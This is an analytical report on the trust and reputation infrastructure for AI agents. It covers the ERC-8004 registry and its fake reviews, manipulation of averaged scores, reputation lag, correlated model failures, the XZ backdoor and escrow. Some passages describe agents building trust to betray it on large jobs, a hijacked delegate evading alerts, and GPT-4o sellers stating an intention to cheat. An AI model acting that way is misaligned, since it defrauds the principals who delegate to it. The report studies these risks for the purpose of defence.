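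eBay later added a guarantee that refunds buyers if an item never arrives or doesn't match its description. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) studied its effects in *Reputation and Regulations*. The extra amount that buyers paid to sellers with eBay's "top rated" badge fell, and more low-quality sellers left the market. Hui and colleagues estimate that the guarantee raised total welfare, the combined gain of buyers and sellers, by 2.9 percent. Ratings had therefore left some problems unsolved, even on a site with years of experience in collecting them. A central operator that could refund buyers reduced those problems, and it also made a good record less valuable.

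### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 has no such operator. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, called *gas*, and nobody can delete it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed using such a ledger to help agents choose partners at other organisations that they have no prior reason to trust. According to Singh (2026), people from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the exchange Coinbase wrote the standard. The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and also runs on other chains, including BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are much lower.

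It has three parts. The *identity registry* gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other software can reach it. Whoever owns the token controls the entry and can sell it. Gatta and colleagues point out that this establishes only a "protocol identity", not an economic one. The registry can show that two reviews concern the same token, but not whether the same company was behind it both times or whether that company owns a hundred other tokens.

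The *reputation registry* stores reviews, each with a number, up to two tags such as "quality" or "response time", and an optional link to a file with details. Reviewers don't need to put up a stake, register, or have dealt with the agent before. The contract (the blockchain program that runs the registry) rejects reviews only from the agent's registered owner and authorised operators.

The *validation registry* would let B ask an independent party to check a particular job. The validator might rerun the work with its own money at stake or verify a cryptographic proof, and would then post a result between 0 and 100. This could supply much of the evidence that reviews lack. But when Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected data for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, they found no validation registry operating on the main networks.

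Earlier drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* had stricter rules for reviewing agents. In the first draft, from August 2025, both the agent and its client had to register, and an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to review it. A later draft no longer required clients to register, but they still needed the agent's signed permission, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The deployed version requires no permission and accepts almost any number, positive or negative.

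Dropping the permission meant that a competitor B never worked for could post a terrible review of B. Requiring B's signature would have prevented that, but it could never have stopped B from praising itself, as the drafters acknowledged, because B could authorise its own fake customers. The requirement also gave B some control over who could criticise it, because B could have refused to sign for customers it expected to be difficult.

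### What was in the registry by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues published their study in June 2026 and revised it in October. It covers all registrations and reviews on three chains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
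| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that named a service. The number that another agent could hire may be lower still. Xiong and colleagues describe the services as live, but they checked only that the file could be retrieved and named a service, not whether the service did what it advertised. One stock description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears in 49,187 entries, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

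An empty entry can be legitimate. A company may reserve a name before its agent is ready, and a platform may register agents in bulk for its users. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. But the registry doesn't distinguish reserved names from working agents, and few owners came back to finish their entries. Owners who registered an agent without a file usually added one within a day or not at all.

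Two other studies found similar results. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by 9 June, and 95 percent of them had no client on record. Agents rarely reviewed other agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites work by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also found many registrations but little activity.

Readers of OB-David's post objected that most dealings between agents happen off the blockchain, so the market could be busy even if the public record is sparse. OB-David largely agreed and added that Ethereum's high fees discourage people from recording anything there. This would explain why Ethereum has few reviews, but not why more than half of the rated agents on Base, where reviews are plentiful, had no readable file by the end of the study.

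Individual reviews can be just as uninformative. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an entry in a public viewer for the registry, shows that agent 1380 on Base received a score of 100 on 5 February. Another QuickNode record shows that agent 9382 on Ethereum received the same score a day later. Both reviews give the same reason, "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments," and neither mentions a job.

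### Four conditions for a usable score

Suppose A looks up B and finds an average of 92. Xiong and colleagues argue that A can rely on this number only under four conditions, and that the registry meets none of them.

The first is that all the reviews measure the same thing on the same scale. But reviewers have used the number for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Sorting by tag doesn't solve this, because people use the same tag in different ways. Of the Ethereum reviews tagged "review", half had scores of 4 or less and a quarter had scores of 86 or more, which suggests that some reviewers were marking out of 5 and others out of 100. If B has two marks of 4 out of 5 and one of 90 out of 100, its average is about 33, although all three customers were happy. If somebody then records B's revenue of $1,600, the average jumps to about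 425.

A score also has to withstand a few dishonest reviews. The contract's summary function returns a plain average, and an average has no defence against extreme values. If B has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, one more review can move the average to any target τ by giving the value

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

Say B has 20 reviews averaging 90, and a competitor wants to bring the average down to 10. The competitor can do this with a single review of 21 × 10 − 20 × 90 = −1,590. Having more honest reviews hardly helps B, because the attacker can just submit a larger negative number. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. The contract accepts positive or negative values as large as 10³⁸.

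Limiting scores to between 0 and 100, as the earlier draft did, would force an attacker to submit more reviews, but the attack would still be cheap. If an agent has 20 honest reviews averaging 40, raising its average to 90 takes 100 fake scores of 100, which cost 27 cents in total at the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per review.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme scores. A median is much better against a single absurd score, but an attacker that can write unlimited reviews only needs to outnumber the honest reviewers. For this agent, 21 fake reviews would control the median for about 6 cents. The study also recommends capping how much each reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. A cap would force the attacker to use many wallets, but those are also cheap. These measures therefore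 help against such an attacker only if something else makes fake reviewers expensive.

The third condition is that each review reflects a real dealing. Reviewers can attach a payment record or a task number, but almost none do. Genuine customers might not have bothered, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone in USDC, a digital dollar, by the method that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had, and the rest wrote about 95 percent of the reviews. Some of the rest may have used a free service, or paid from another wallet or in another way, but that seems unlikely to explain most of 120,000 reviews.

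Finally, faking a score should cost more than the fake score can earn. On Base, a single review at the top of the scale costs $0.0027 and can lift the median rated agent's score above 90. The median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. They left out payments they couldn't assign to a single agent, so the true amounts may be larger.

The market was also small. Agents with traceable payments had received an average of $16.74 each. Xiong and colleagues don't show that any buyer chose an agent because of a faked score, and they leave that question to later work. The study is strong evidence that the scores are easy to fake, but it doesn't establish that the fakes have cost anyone money.

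### Does a shared funder mean a fake reviewer?

The finding that 59 to 91 percent of reviewers were flagged as coordinated depends on one method. A new wallet can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it the chain's own currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. If several reviewers' wallets led back to the same source, they flagged all of those reviewers as one group.

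This is a sensible way to catch somebody who creates fifty wallets and funds each one from a main account, but it also catches people who have nothing in common except their exchange. Customers often withdraw their first coins from an exchange such as Binance or Coinbase, which pays many customers from the same few hot wallets. If a hundred strangers withdraw from one hot wallet and later write honest reviews, the method flags all of them.

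Researchers already knew about this problem from airdrops, in which a project gives away tokens and people create extra wallets to claim more than their share. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) warns that a detector may mistake ordinary users for Sybil identities because an exchange funded them all. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) removed institutions' hot wallets from its data before looking for cheats, because those wallets are unlikely to be Sybil addresses. Xiong and colleagues cite the 2025 paper. They exclude smart contracts as funders but don't mention exchange wallets, and a hot wallet normally isn't a smart contract, so their filter would miss it. The omission could matter a great deal here, since Binance launched BNB Smart Chain and Coinbase launched Base.

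How far it distorts the results probably differs by chain, as a comparison of how much each group wrote suggests.

| | Reviews per flagged reviewer | Reviews per other reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | about 3 | about 11 |
| BNB Smart Chain | about 630 | about 35 |
| Base | about 41 | about 32 |

The result for BNB Smart Chain hardly depends on the funding method, because one group of 20 wallets there posted reviews in a pattern that unconnected customers don't produce. The group wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, and almost three-quarters of those reviews gave a score of 70. On its busiest day, it posted a review every 14 seconds.

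On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers wrote far fewer reviews than the others. This would happen if many were ordinary people with accounts at the same exchange, or if careful cheats used each wallet only a few times. Removing the flagged reviews lowered the typical affected agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents that offered a service. Both cheats promoting their own agents and satisfied customers would produce this pattern. The 73.5 percent figure for Ethereum is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what this method can detect.

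The payment records on Base raise another doubt. Reviewers there attached proof of payment to 770 reviews, and the method flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs are worthless because a reviewer can write anything in that field. Yet an appendix to their paper traces 669 of the proofs to real payments, all but one of which went through the same escrow service. More than 600 of the flagged reviews must therefore refer to a real payment. Reviewers may have copied someone else's payment from the public ledger, or sellers may have paid themselves. But some of these reviewers could be genuine customers whose wallets came from the same platform.

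The method also misses some fakes. It ignores smart contracts, so a cheat can avoid detection by sending the money through one. In one such case, found by other means, an operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive.

Even a correctly flagged group of wallets may not be trying to deceive anyone. It might belong to a monitoring company that runs hundreds of automatic tests and publishes the results as reviews. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 9 points among agents that also had other reviews, and on Base they made almost no difference, which doesn't look like sellers praising themselves. A's software should still count such a group as one reviewer, however many wallets it uses.

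*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites the same figures but calls the groups "candidate" campaigns. Xiong and colleagues also use that word when they explain their method, and it is more accurate than their summary of results, which states that the flagged reviewers show coordinated Sybil behaviour. An average score would be unreliable even if every flagged reviewer turned out to be honest, because the scales are incompatible, evidence is missing and a review costs a fraction of a cent.

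### Raw material for somebody else's score

Defenders of ERC-8004 can reply that nobody was supposed to use the plain average. The drafters conceded that fake identities could inflate an agent's reputation, and they expected specialised services to build scores from the public data. The deployed contract calculates an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include. On this view, the registry is only meant to publish reviews, and filtering out the unreliable ones is left to whoever uses them.

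Xiong and colleagues accept that the openness is deliberate, but they don't think it makes the scores reliable. A list of reviewers helps only if A knows whom to put on it, and the services that were supposed to rate reviewers don't exist yet. Tags don't have agreed meanings. An outside service that calculates a more sophisticated score still has to use the same reviews, most of which lack evidence. The researchers also checked whether agents registered on more than one chain had consistent scores, and found no significant correlation between an agent's score on one chain and its score on another.

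The services that have appeared so far partly support this answer. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes one that adjusts scores by the number of reviews. An agent with a single review has its score halved, and an agent needs 1,024 reviews to get full credit. Like the beta rule, this guards against small samples, but it rewards the number of reviews, which is the cheapest thing to fake. At Base's median fee, 1,024 reviews cost about $2.76. TAP also adds a bonus for agents with reviews on several chains, which a cheat could also earn with fake reviews.

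TAP's penalties are more promising. Someone with the "slasher" role can deduct points from an agent for misconduct, and the deduction stays on its record even if the agent unlinks the entry where the misconduct happened. But the slasher has to investigate complaints and resist bribes, so the open registry would depend on a judge rather like the one in Milgrom and colleagues' model of the medieval fairs.

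That answer is weaker for services that ignore the reviews, such as Anduin, a ranking that Ramji and colleagues built from settled payments without changing the payment protocol. Such a service could still use ERC-8004 as a directory that connects names to wallets. But this works only if each agent has its own wallet, and Xiong and colleagues often couldn't tell which of several agents sharing a wallet had received a payment.

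The defence shows that an open registry can be a reasonable part of a reputation system, but somebody still has to decide which reviews to believe, and A has to trust whoever does that. eBay does this work itself and pays for it with a cut of each sale. ERC-8004 leaves it to volunteers and start-ups, and by May few of them had taken it on.

### Changes since May

The number of registered identities has kept growing. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 in blockchain-based agent markets by October 2026. That count may cover more chains than the three in the earlier study, so it doesn't show that registrations on those three tripled. Also, in May the number of identities was a poor guide to the number of working agents.

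The rule on evidence stayed the same. *SoK* (2026), an October survey of the systems that agents use to trade, reports that ERC-8004 authenticates whoever writes a review but still makes proof of completed work optional. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the team behind the standard and took its comments into account in their October revision, which still uses the data from May. They want the next version to do several things differently:

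- publish a standard test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it from searches
- give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for an overall rating
- require each review to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task, or at least report separately how many reviews have such evidence
- make reviews more expensive as their influence grows, for instance through a stake that a dishonest reviewer forfeits
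- group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap what each group can contribute

The first two would burden honest users very little. The last would repeat the exchange problem in a more harmful form, because everyone who withdrew coins from the same hot wallet would share one reviewer's influence. A registry that adopted it would first need a reliable list of exchange wallets and someone to keep the list up to date.

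Tying reviews to payments would probably help most. It would bring ERC-8004 closer to eBay, where a reviewer must have bought something. It would also have ruled out nearly every review in the study, and OB-David worried, in a discussion of their own findings, that stricter verification might drive away the few genuine participants. Free services would need other evidence, such as a signed record of the task.

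Proof of payment doesn't show that a review is honest, either. If B's company pays B from a second wallet, it gets the money back, minus fees. Suppose an escrow service keeps 5 percent. A hundred fake purchases of $1 each would then cost B's company $5 and produce a hundred reviews with valid proof of payment. That is about 18 times the 27 cents that a hundred reviews cost on Base in May, but still very little if the reviews persuade A to hand over $500. A could weight each review by the fee its writer couldn't get back. The hundred fake reviews would then have a total weight of $5, which A could compare with the amount it was about to entrust to B.

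## How does reputation fail when nothing limits the damage?

An accurate record of an agent's past behavior doesn't restrict what the agent can do next, so agent A could still lose everything it entrusts to agent B. This would be true even in a registry with none of ERC-8004's faults, where every review came from a real customer and nobody could reset an identity, create Sybil reviewers or secretly change the model behind an established name.

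### Harm that A can't undo

Suppose A lends B its customer list so B can estimate how much computing power a sales campaign needs, and B sells the list to a competitor. When A finds out, it records the betrayal and never hires B again, but the competitor keeps the list. If B had stolen money instead, A would be slightly better off, because a court might recover some of it if B's company still had any.

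After a theft, the record protects only A's later jobs and B's other customers, and only once somebody notices the theft. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call the delay before then *reputation lag*. If B does 1,000 jobs a year at $500 each and customers need two weeks to discover a theft, B can steal the payment for about 38 jobs, or $19,000, before the first complaint appears.

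Tomašev and colleagues therefore want delegators to consider whether a task can be reversed. A can throw away a bad draft of an email but can't take back one that B has sent. If a reversible step fails, A's software can give it to another agent, but if a critical, irreversible step fails, the software should stop the work or bring in a human. The paper also proposes a *circuit breaker*, which cancels an agent's live permissions as soon as its score drops sharply. This could protect customers whose jobs were still running when the first complaint arrived, but not the 38 whom B had already robbed.

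It can be hard to tell which tasks are reversible. A seemingly harmless task like drafting an email may require B to read the customer list, and A can't make B forget what it has read.

### What 300 clean jobs leave open

Now suppose B is honest and A worries only about a rare accident, such as an error that sends the whole payment to the wrong account. B has done 300 jobs without one.

If the chance of an accident is p on every job, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, A can rule out any p that would make such a long clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives, for n above about 30,

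p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean jobs, A therefore can't exclude an accident rate of 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used this *rule of three* to warn surgeons who reported no complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

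The table shows A's average loss per task if an accident costs it the whole amount.

| What A assumes after B's 300 clean jobs | Chance of an accident | $500 task | $1 million task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest rate that the record leaves open | 1% | $5 | $10,000 |
| The beta rule's estimate, 1/302 | 0.33% | $1.66 | $3,311 |
| The beta rule, also counting 10,000 clean jobs by similar agents | 0.0097% | $0.05 | $97 |

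As a share of the money, the two tasks are equally risky. But A may delegate hundreds of $500 tasks, so its losses average out, and only one $1 million task, where a single accident could bankrupt it. Delegating the larger task may also not save A much more work. To be confident that the average loss on the $1 million task is no more than $5, A would need to see 600,000 clean jobs, which would take B 600 years at 1,000 jobs a year.

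But A shouldn't treat the 1 percent upper limit as its best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in later decisions as a precaution can backfire, and recommends using everything one knows about the risk. The last row of the table does this, and the expected loss falls to about a hundredth of the figure in the first row. Most of that drop comes from A's belief that B resembles other agents, and that belief is hardest to justify for a new kind of agent or an unusual task.

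The rule of three also describes the risk of a single job, while A usually plans many. At an accident rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one accident in the next 300 jobs is about 95 percent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests that check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose a hijacked delegate needs A's password, an approval code and a way to silence A's alerts, and each attempt to get one of them has a 1 percent chance of success. If every failure makes it start over, about one run in a million succeeds. If it keeps what it has already obtained, it needs only about 300 attempts on average, yet the same clean record of single attempts could fit either case.

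Long jobs may also be riskier than short ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses a chatbot codenamed Sydney, whose behaviour worsened within a single session.

Better testing helps somewhat. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a tester who can fix or plan for known failures and wants to know the chance of a new kind. The classic Good–Turing method estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of jobs. If three kinds of failure each appeared once in 300 jobs, the estimated chance that the next job brings a new kind is about 1 percent.

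Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the tester checks it or when the tester stops. This matters when a delegator keeps checking a record until it looks good enough. If A restarts its count after every accident, even an agent that has an accident in one job out of a hundred will eventually complete 300 jobs in a row without one.

All of these methods need a record of many jobs and assume that those jobs resemble the next one. Li and colleagues' method can adjust for a different mix of tasks if the tester knows how the mix differs, but not for an agent that behaves well only until it gets a job worth stealing from.

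### Honest on small jobs, dishonest on large ones

Kerr and Cohen tested whether this kind of dishonesty pays. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate strategy. In one version, these "smart" sellers delivered small orders but took the money for large ones and sent nothing, while making enough honest sales to look reliable. Buyers always reported truthfully.

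The table shows how much each kind of cheat earned as a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

| How the market judges sellers | Cheating at random | Cheating on large sales |
|---|---|---|
| Beta rule, using every buyer's reports | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS: own experience first, then others' reports | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh: own experience first, then neighbours' reports | 82% | 200% |
| Tran and Cohen: own experience only | 122% | 146% |
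| Basic Trunits: the operator limits each seller's sales | 0% | 35% |

Most of the systems handled random cheating well, but cheating on large sales was more profitable than honesty under every system except Basic Trunits. The beta rule, for instance, gave small and large sales equal weight as evidence. TRAVOS did worst, apparently because buyers with enough experience of a seller stopped listening to other buyers' warnings. A delegator that relies on a private memory, as Windley recommends, could make the same mistake.

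These figures come from one example run per system, though Kerr and Cohen report very consistent results between runs. They also did not try to optimise the cheats' settings, so a capable agent could probably earn more. Language models can at least generate the idea for this trick, since GPT-4o sellers in 23 percent of Lei and colleagues' interviews expressed an intention to exploit the difference between small and large sales.

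Basic Trunits did better because a seller needs trust points in proportion to the size of each sale and loses them if it cheats. The market's operator blocks any sale for which the seller has too few points, so the system depends on an enforcer as well as a record. A could weight jobs by their value without an operator. The ordinary beta rule gives B a score of 0.98 after 40 honest $5 jobs. If A gives each job one unit of weight per $100, those jobs count as only two kept promises, and B scores 0.75. B would then have to do more honest work before a large theft, but it could still do several $500 jobs honestly and then steal $50,000.

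An agent may even be able to build trust and betray it repeatedly. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that it can do so forever under four trust models, including Yu and Singh's. Under a fifth, AER, no single fixed cycle works forever, and the agent needs more good behaviour each time to regain the same level of trust. But AER doesn't prevent the first betrayal, which may be all B needs if it steals $1 million.

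### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024, a contributor calling themselves Jia Tan nearly used a good record to break into computers around the world. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils, a free data-compression package that many Linux systems include.

- **October 2021.** Tan sends in a first, harmless improvement, and more follow.
- **April to June 2022.** Unfamiliar accounts, probably fakes, complain that the volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, is too slow and press him to hand over the project.
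- **December 2022.** By the end of the month, Tan can change the code directly. In March 2023, Tan publishes a release.
- **February 2024.** Tan hides a backdoor in files that look like test data. On certain Linux systems, it would let an attacker run any command without logging in.
- **March 2024.** Andres Freund, a software developer, discovers the backdoor and warns the public.

Much of Tan's early work seems to have been genuine. Each useful contribution gave Collin another reason to grant Tan more power, and would have raised any reputation score based on such contributions. A reviewer who checked Tan's history in January 2024 would have found more than two years of useful work.

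Reputation had little to do with stopping the attack, because Freund found a fault in the software rather than in Tan's history. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux and one that updates continuously, but according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Freund apparently caught it before anyone could exploit it. Another developer had separately proposed removing the link between XZ and a system component that the backdoor relied on. This change would apparently have defeated the attack whether or not anybody suspected Tan.

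Building a reputation slowly may be less of a burden for AI agents than for people. Tan spent more than two years on one project, but an operator could presumably have agents build honest histories on hundreds of projects at once and betray only the most valuable.

### Choosing easy jobs

An agent can also get a misleading record without betraying anyone, by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose B and C have each done 100 jobs.

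| | Easy jobs done well | Hard jobs done well | All jobs done well |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 94 of 95 | 2 of 5 | 96 of 100 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 80 of 100 |

The beta rule gives B a score of 0.95 and C a score of 0.79, although C has the higher success rate on both kinds of job. If A needs a hard job done and counts only hard jobs, B scores 0.43 and C scores 0.74.

If most delegators look at the overall score, C loses business by accepting hard jobs and has a reason to start refusing them. A surgeon whose hospital publishes survival rates has a similar reason to avoid very ill patients.

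Tomašev and colleagues warn of this and propose replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills. This helps if somebody independent judges how hard each job is. Within a category such as contract review, B can still pick the short contracts, and it may recognise a difficult one before A does. Publishing B's refusals would expose this, but it would also penalise agents that sensibly turn down work they can't do. A marketplace could instead require every agent to do a few randomly assigned jobs, and compare agents on those.

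Tomašev and colleagues also propose that delegators keep splitting a task until someone can verify each piece, which could make the problem worse. The evidence about each piece is more reliable, but B's record then contains many small, checkable jobs and little evidence of how B handles an open-ended one.

### Separate records, one model

A might keep C in reserve in case B fails. B and C belong to different companies, and each fails on about one evening in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will fail on only about one evening in 10,000. But if they run on the same model, one malicious web page or unusual request may make both fail, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains.

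If each fails with probability p and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, both fail about once in 142 evenings if ρ = 0.7, and about once in 246 if ρ = 0.4.

These two correlations come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, who had language models bet on the answers to two-choice questions. Copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.7. The researchers estimate how many independent forecasters N such agents are worth with the formula

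N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.7, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more hardly helps because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. The ten-agent market answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, no better than one agent alone, which answered 70.2 percent correctly. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. But the models were small, and the questions focused on popular misconceptions, which may have encouraged shared mistakes. The correlation for payment errors could be quite different.

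*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations do not by themselves show that the models share misconceptions, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters that always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors.

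Computer code provides better evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and others of twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance, and a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) finds that errors are more correlated among larger models and among models from the same company, so better models may not solve the problem.

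Shared models can also distort the evidence in B's record. If ten delegators check B's work with the same model, they will tend to miss the same faults, so their ten good reviews may provide little more evidence than one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Combining several agents' records has a similar problem. Suppose ten agents each work the same 300 nights without an accident. If accidents strike each agent independently, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent per job, based on their 3,000 jobs. But for an event that would hit all ten at once, such as a faulty update to their shared model, A has seen only 300 nights and can't rule out a rate of 1 percent per night.

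A can reduce the risk by choosing a backup that runs on a different model, if companies reveal which models they use. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider requiring this disclosure. Choosing a different supplier isn't enough, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of providers may overstate how different the models are. A would do better to measure how often two agents fail on the same jobs, though it will have little data if failures are rare. One advantage of a shared model is that when B fails, A has a reason to test C before C makes the same mistake.

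### Complaints that are false or missing

A record of only true reports can still be misleading if some customers keep quiet. Suppose B does 100 jobs and breaks its promise on ten of them. All 90 satisfied customers report, but seven of the other ten stay silent because they fear that B will give them a bad rating in return or refuse to work for them again. B's record then shows 90 kept promises and three broken ones, so the beta rule gives it a score of 0.96 instead of the 0.89 it would have if everyone had reported.

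Each of those seven customers may be making a sensible choice, because a complaint mostly helps other people. If A has a 30 percent chance of facing retaliation that would cost it $100, complaining costs it $30 on average and may bring it nothing. eBay had this problem when buyers and sellers rated each other. In 2008, it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

Customers can abuse complaints too. A might receive good machines, demand its money back anyway and threaten B with a bad review. One false report lowers the score of an agent with 300 clean jobs from 0.997 to 0.993, but it lowers the score of a newcomer with five from 0.86 to 0.75. The newcomer may therefore give the refund even though it did nothing wrong. Proving its innocence later may not undo the damage, as the Maghribi trader Abūn ben Sadaqa seems to have found.

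Some unfair reports are honest mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a trustworthy agent may be blamed for carrying out a human's malicious instruction, and they want audits to distinguish this from the agent's own failures. However, their circuit breaker could make false reports more dangerous, because a competitor that can suddenly push B's score down may be able to cut off B's permissions in the middle of other customers' jobs.

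Measures against retaliation often make false accusations easier. Anonymity, for example, protects liars as well as honest customers. Requiring signed evidence deters liars, but it also makes honest complaints more work and rules out many complaints about quality. Publishing both sides' reviews at the same moment does less harm and prevents either side from writing its review in response to the other's, although B can still refuse the customer's next job. A registry could do this and also require evidence for accusations serious enough to lose an agent most of its business.

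### Where the delegation loop breaks

The table matches each failure to a step in Windley's loop.

| Failure | Step that breaks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy jobs | 1. B promises bounded behaviour | B promises only what it can easily deliver |
| Rare disasters | 2. A weighs the promise against its memory | B's clean record is too short to rule out a disaster |
| Building trust to betray it | 3. A issues a credential | A entrusts B with far more than B has ever handled honestly |
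| Shared-model failure | 4. B acts | B and its backup fail together |
| Irreversible harm | 5. A observes the outcome | A discovers the harm too late to undo it |
| False accusations and retaliation | 6. A updates its record | A counts false complaints and never hears some of the true ones |

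## What do hard limits add, and what do they cost?

Agent B's company can switch off its own software, so a hard limit that protects agent A has to be in a system that B needs but doesn't run. That could be A's bank, the company selling the computing time, or a third party that holds the money.

### Caps and credentials

Suppose B has a payment key to A's account, which holds $20,000. How much B can take depends on how the spending cap is worded. If the bank allows $500 per payment, B can empty the account in 40 payments. If it allows $500 per day with no end date, B can take $15,000 in a month. A's exposure drops to $500 only if the bank caps the total at $500 and stops honouring the key at midnight.

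Sellers can't enforce that total by themselves. If B shows the same credential to two sellers, each sees valid permission to spend $500 and neither knows about the other's sale, so B can spend $1,000. A system that every payment passes through therefore has to check the total.

A seller can enforce limits that the bank can't check. It can accept orders only for computing time and deliver the machines only to A. A could still lose $500, since B could order useless machines, but B can no longer keep the money or use the machines itself. B's company now gains nothing by cheating unless it has a deal with the seller.

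Tomašev and colleagues recommend similarly narrow permissions for high-stakes work. An agent would receive access only when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends. The permission would cover only specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. Sellers and banks must be able to verify these permissions for this to work. In his World Economic Forum article, Shikiar names Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as early work on such verification.

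### Escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the payment until somebody approves the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for how agents can do this on Ethereum.

1. A creates a job and names B as the provider. It also sets an expiry time and names an evaluator, who will decide whether the work is acceptable.
2. A and B agree on a price, and A pays $500 into the escrow contract. A can't withdraw the money after that.
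3. B does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash.
4. The evaluator either approves the work, and the contract pays B, or rejects it, and the contract refunds A.
5. If the evaluator has done neither when the job expires, anyone can trigger the refund.

If B buys the machines with its own $480 and the evaluator judges correctly, A can't lose any money, though it may waste the evening. B now bears the risk. It loses $480 if the evaluator wrongly rejects the work or doesn't respond, and the standard has no appeal process.

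If B doesn't have $480 to spare, A has to advance it. The escrow protects only B's $20 fee, so A could lose the $480. One of Crapis and colleagues' own examples has this weakness. A client hires an agent to convert one currency into another, and the contract passes the client's capital to the agent at the start. If the agent never delivers, the refund covers only the fee. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding the fee in escrow, with optional underwriting for the capital.

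Escrow also leaves both sides at risk from a dishonest evaluator. A can name itself as the evaluator, but it could then use the machines all evening and reject them. An outside evaluator could take a bribe from B. An April survey of security in agent commerce, also titled *SoK*, adds that B's company might secretly run the evaluator or flood the pool of evaluators with Sybil identities.

Software can replace the evaluator when a task has a checkable answer. The October survey *SoK* tested this by running the ERC-8183 contract on scripted cases in which the job was to compute a document's hash.

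| Who decides | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the evaluator's account | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
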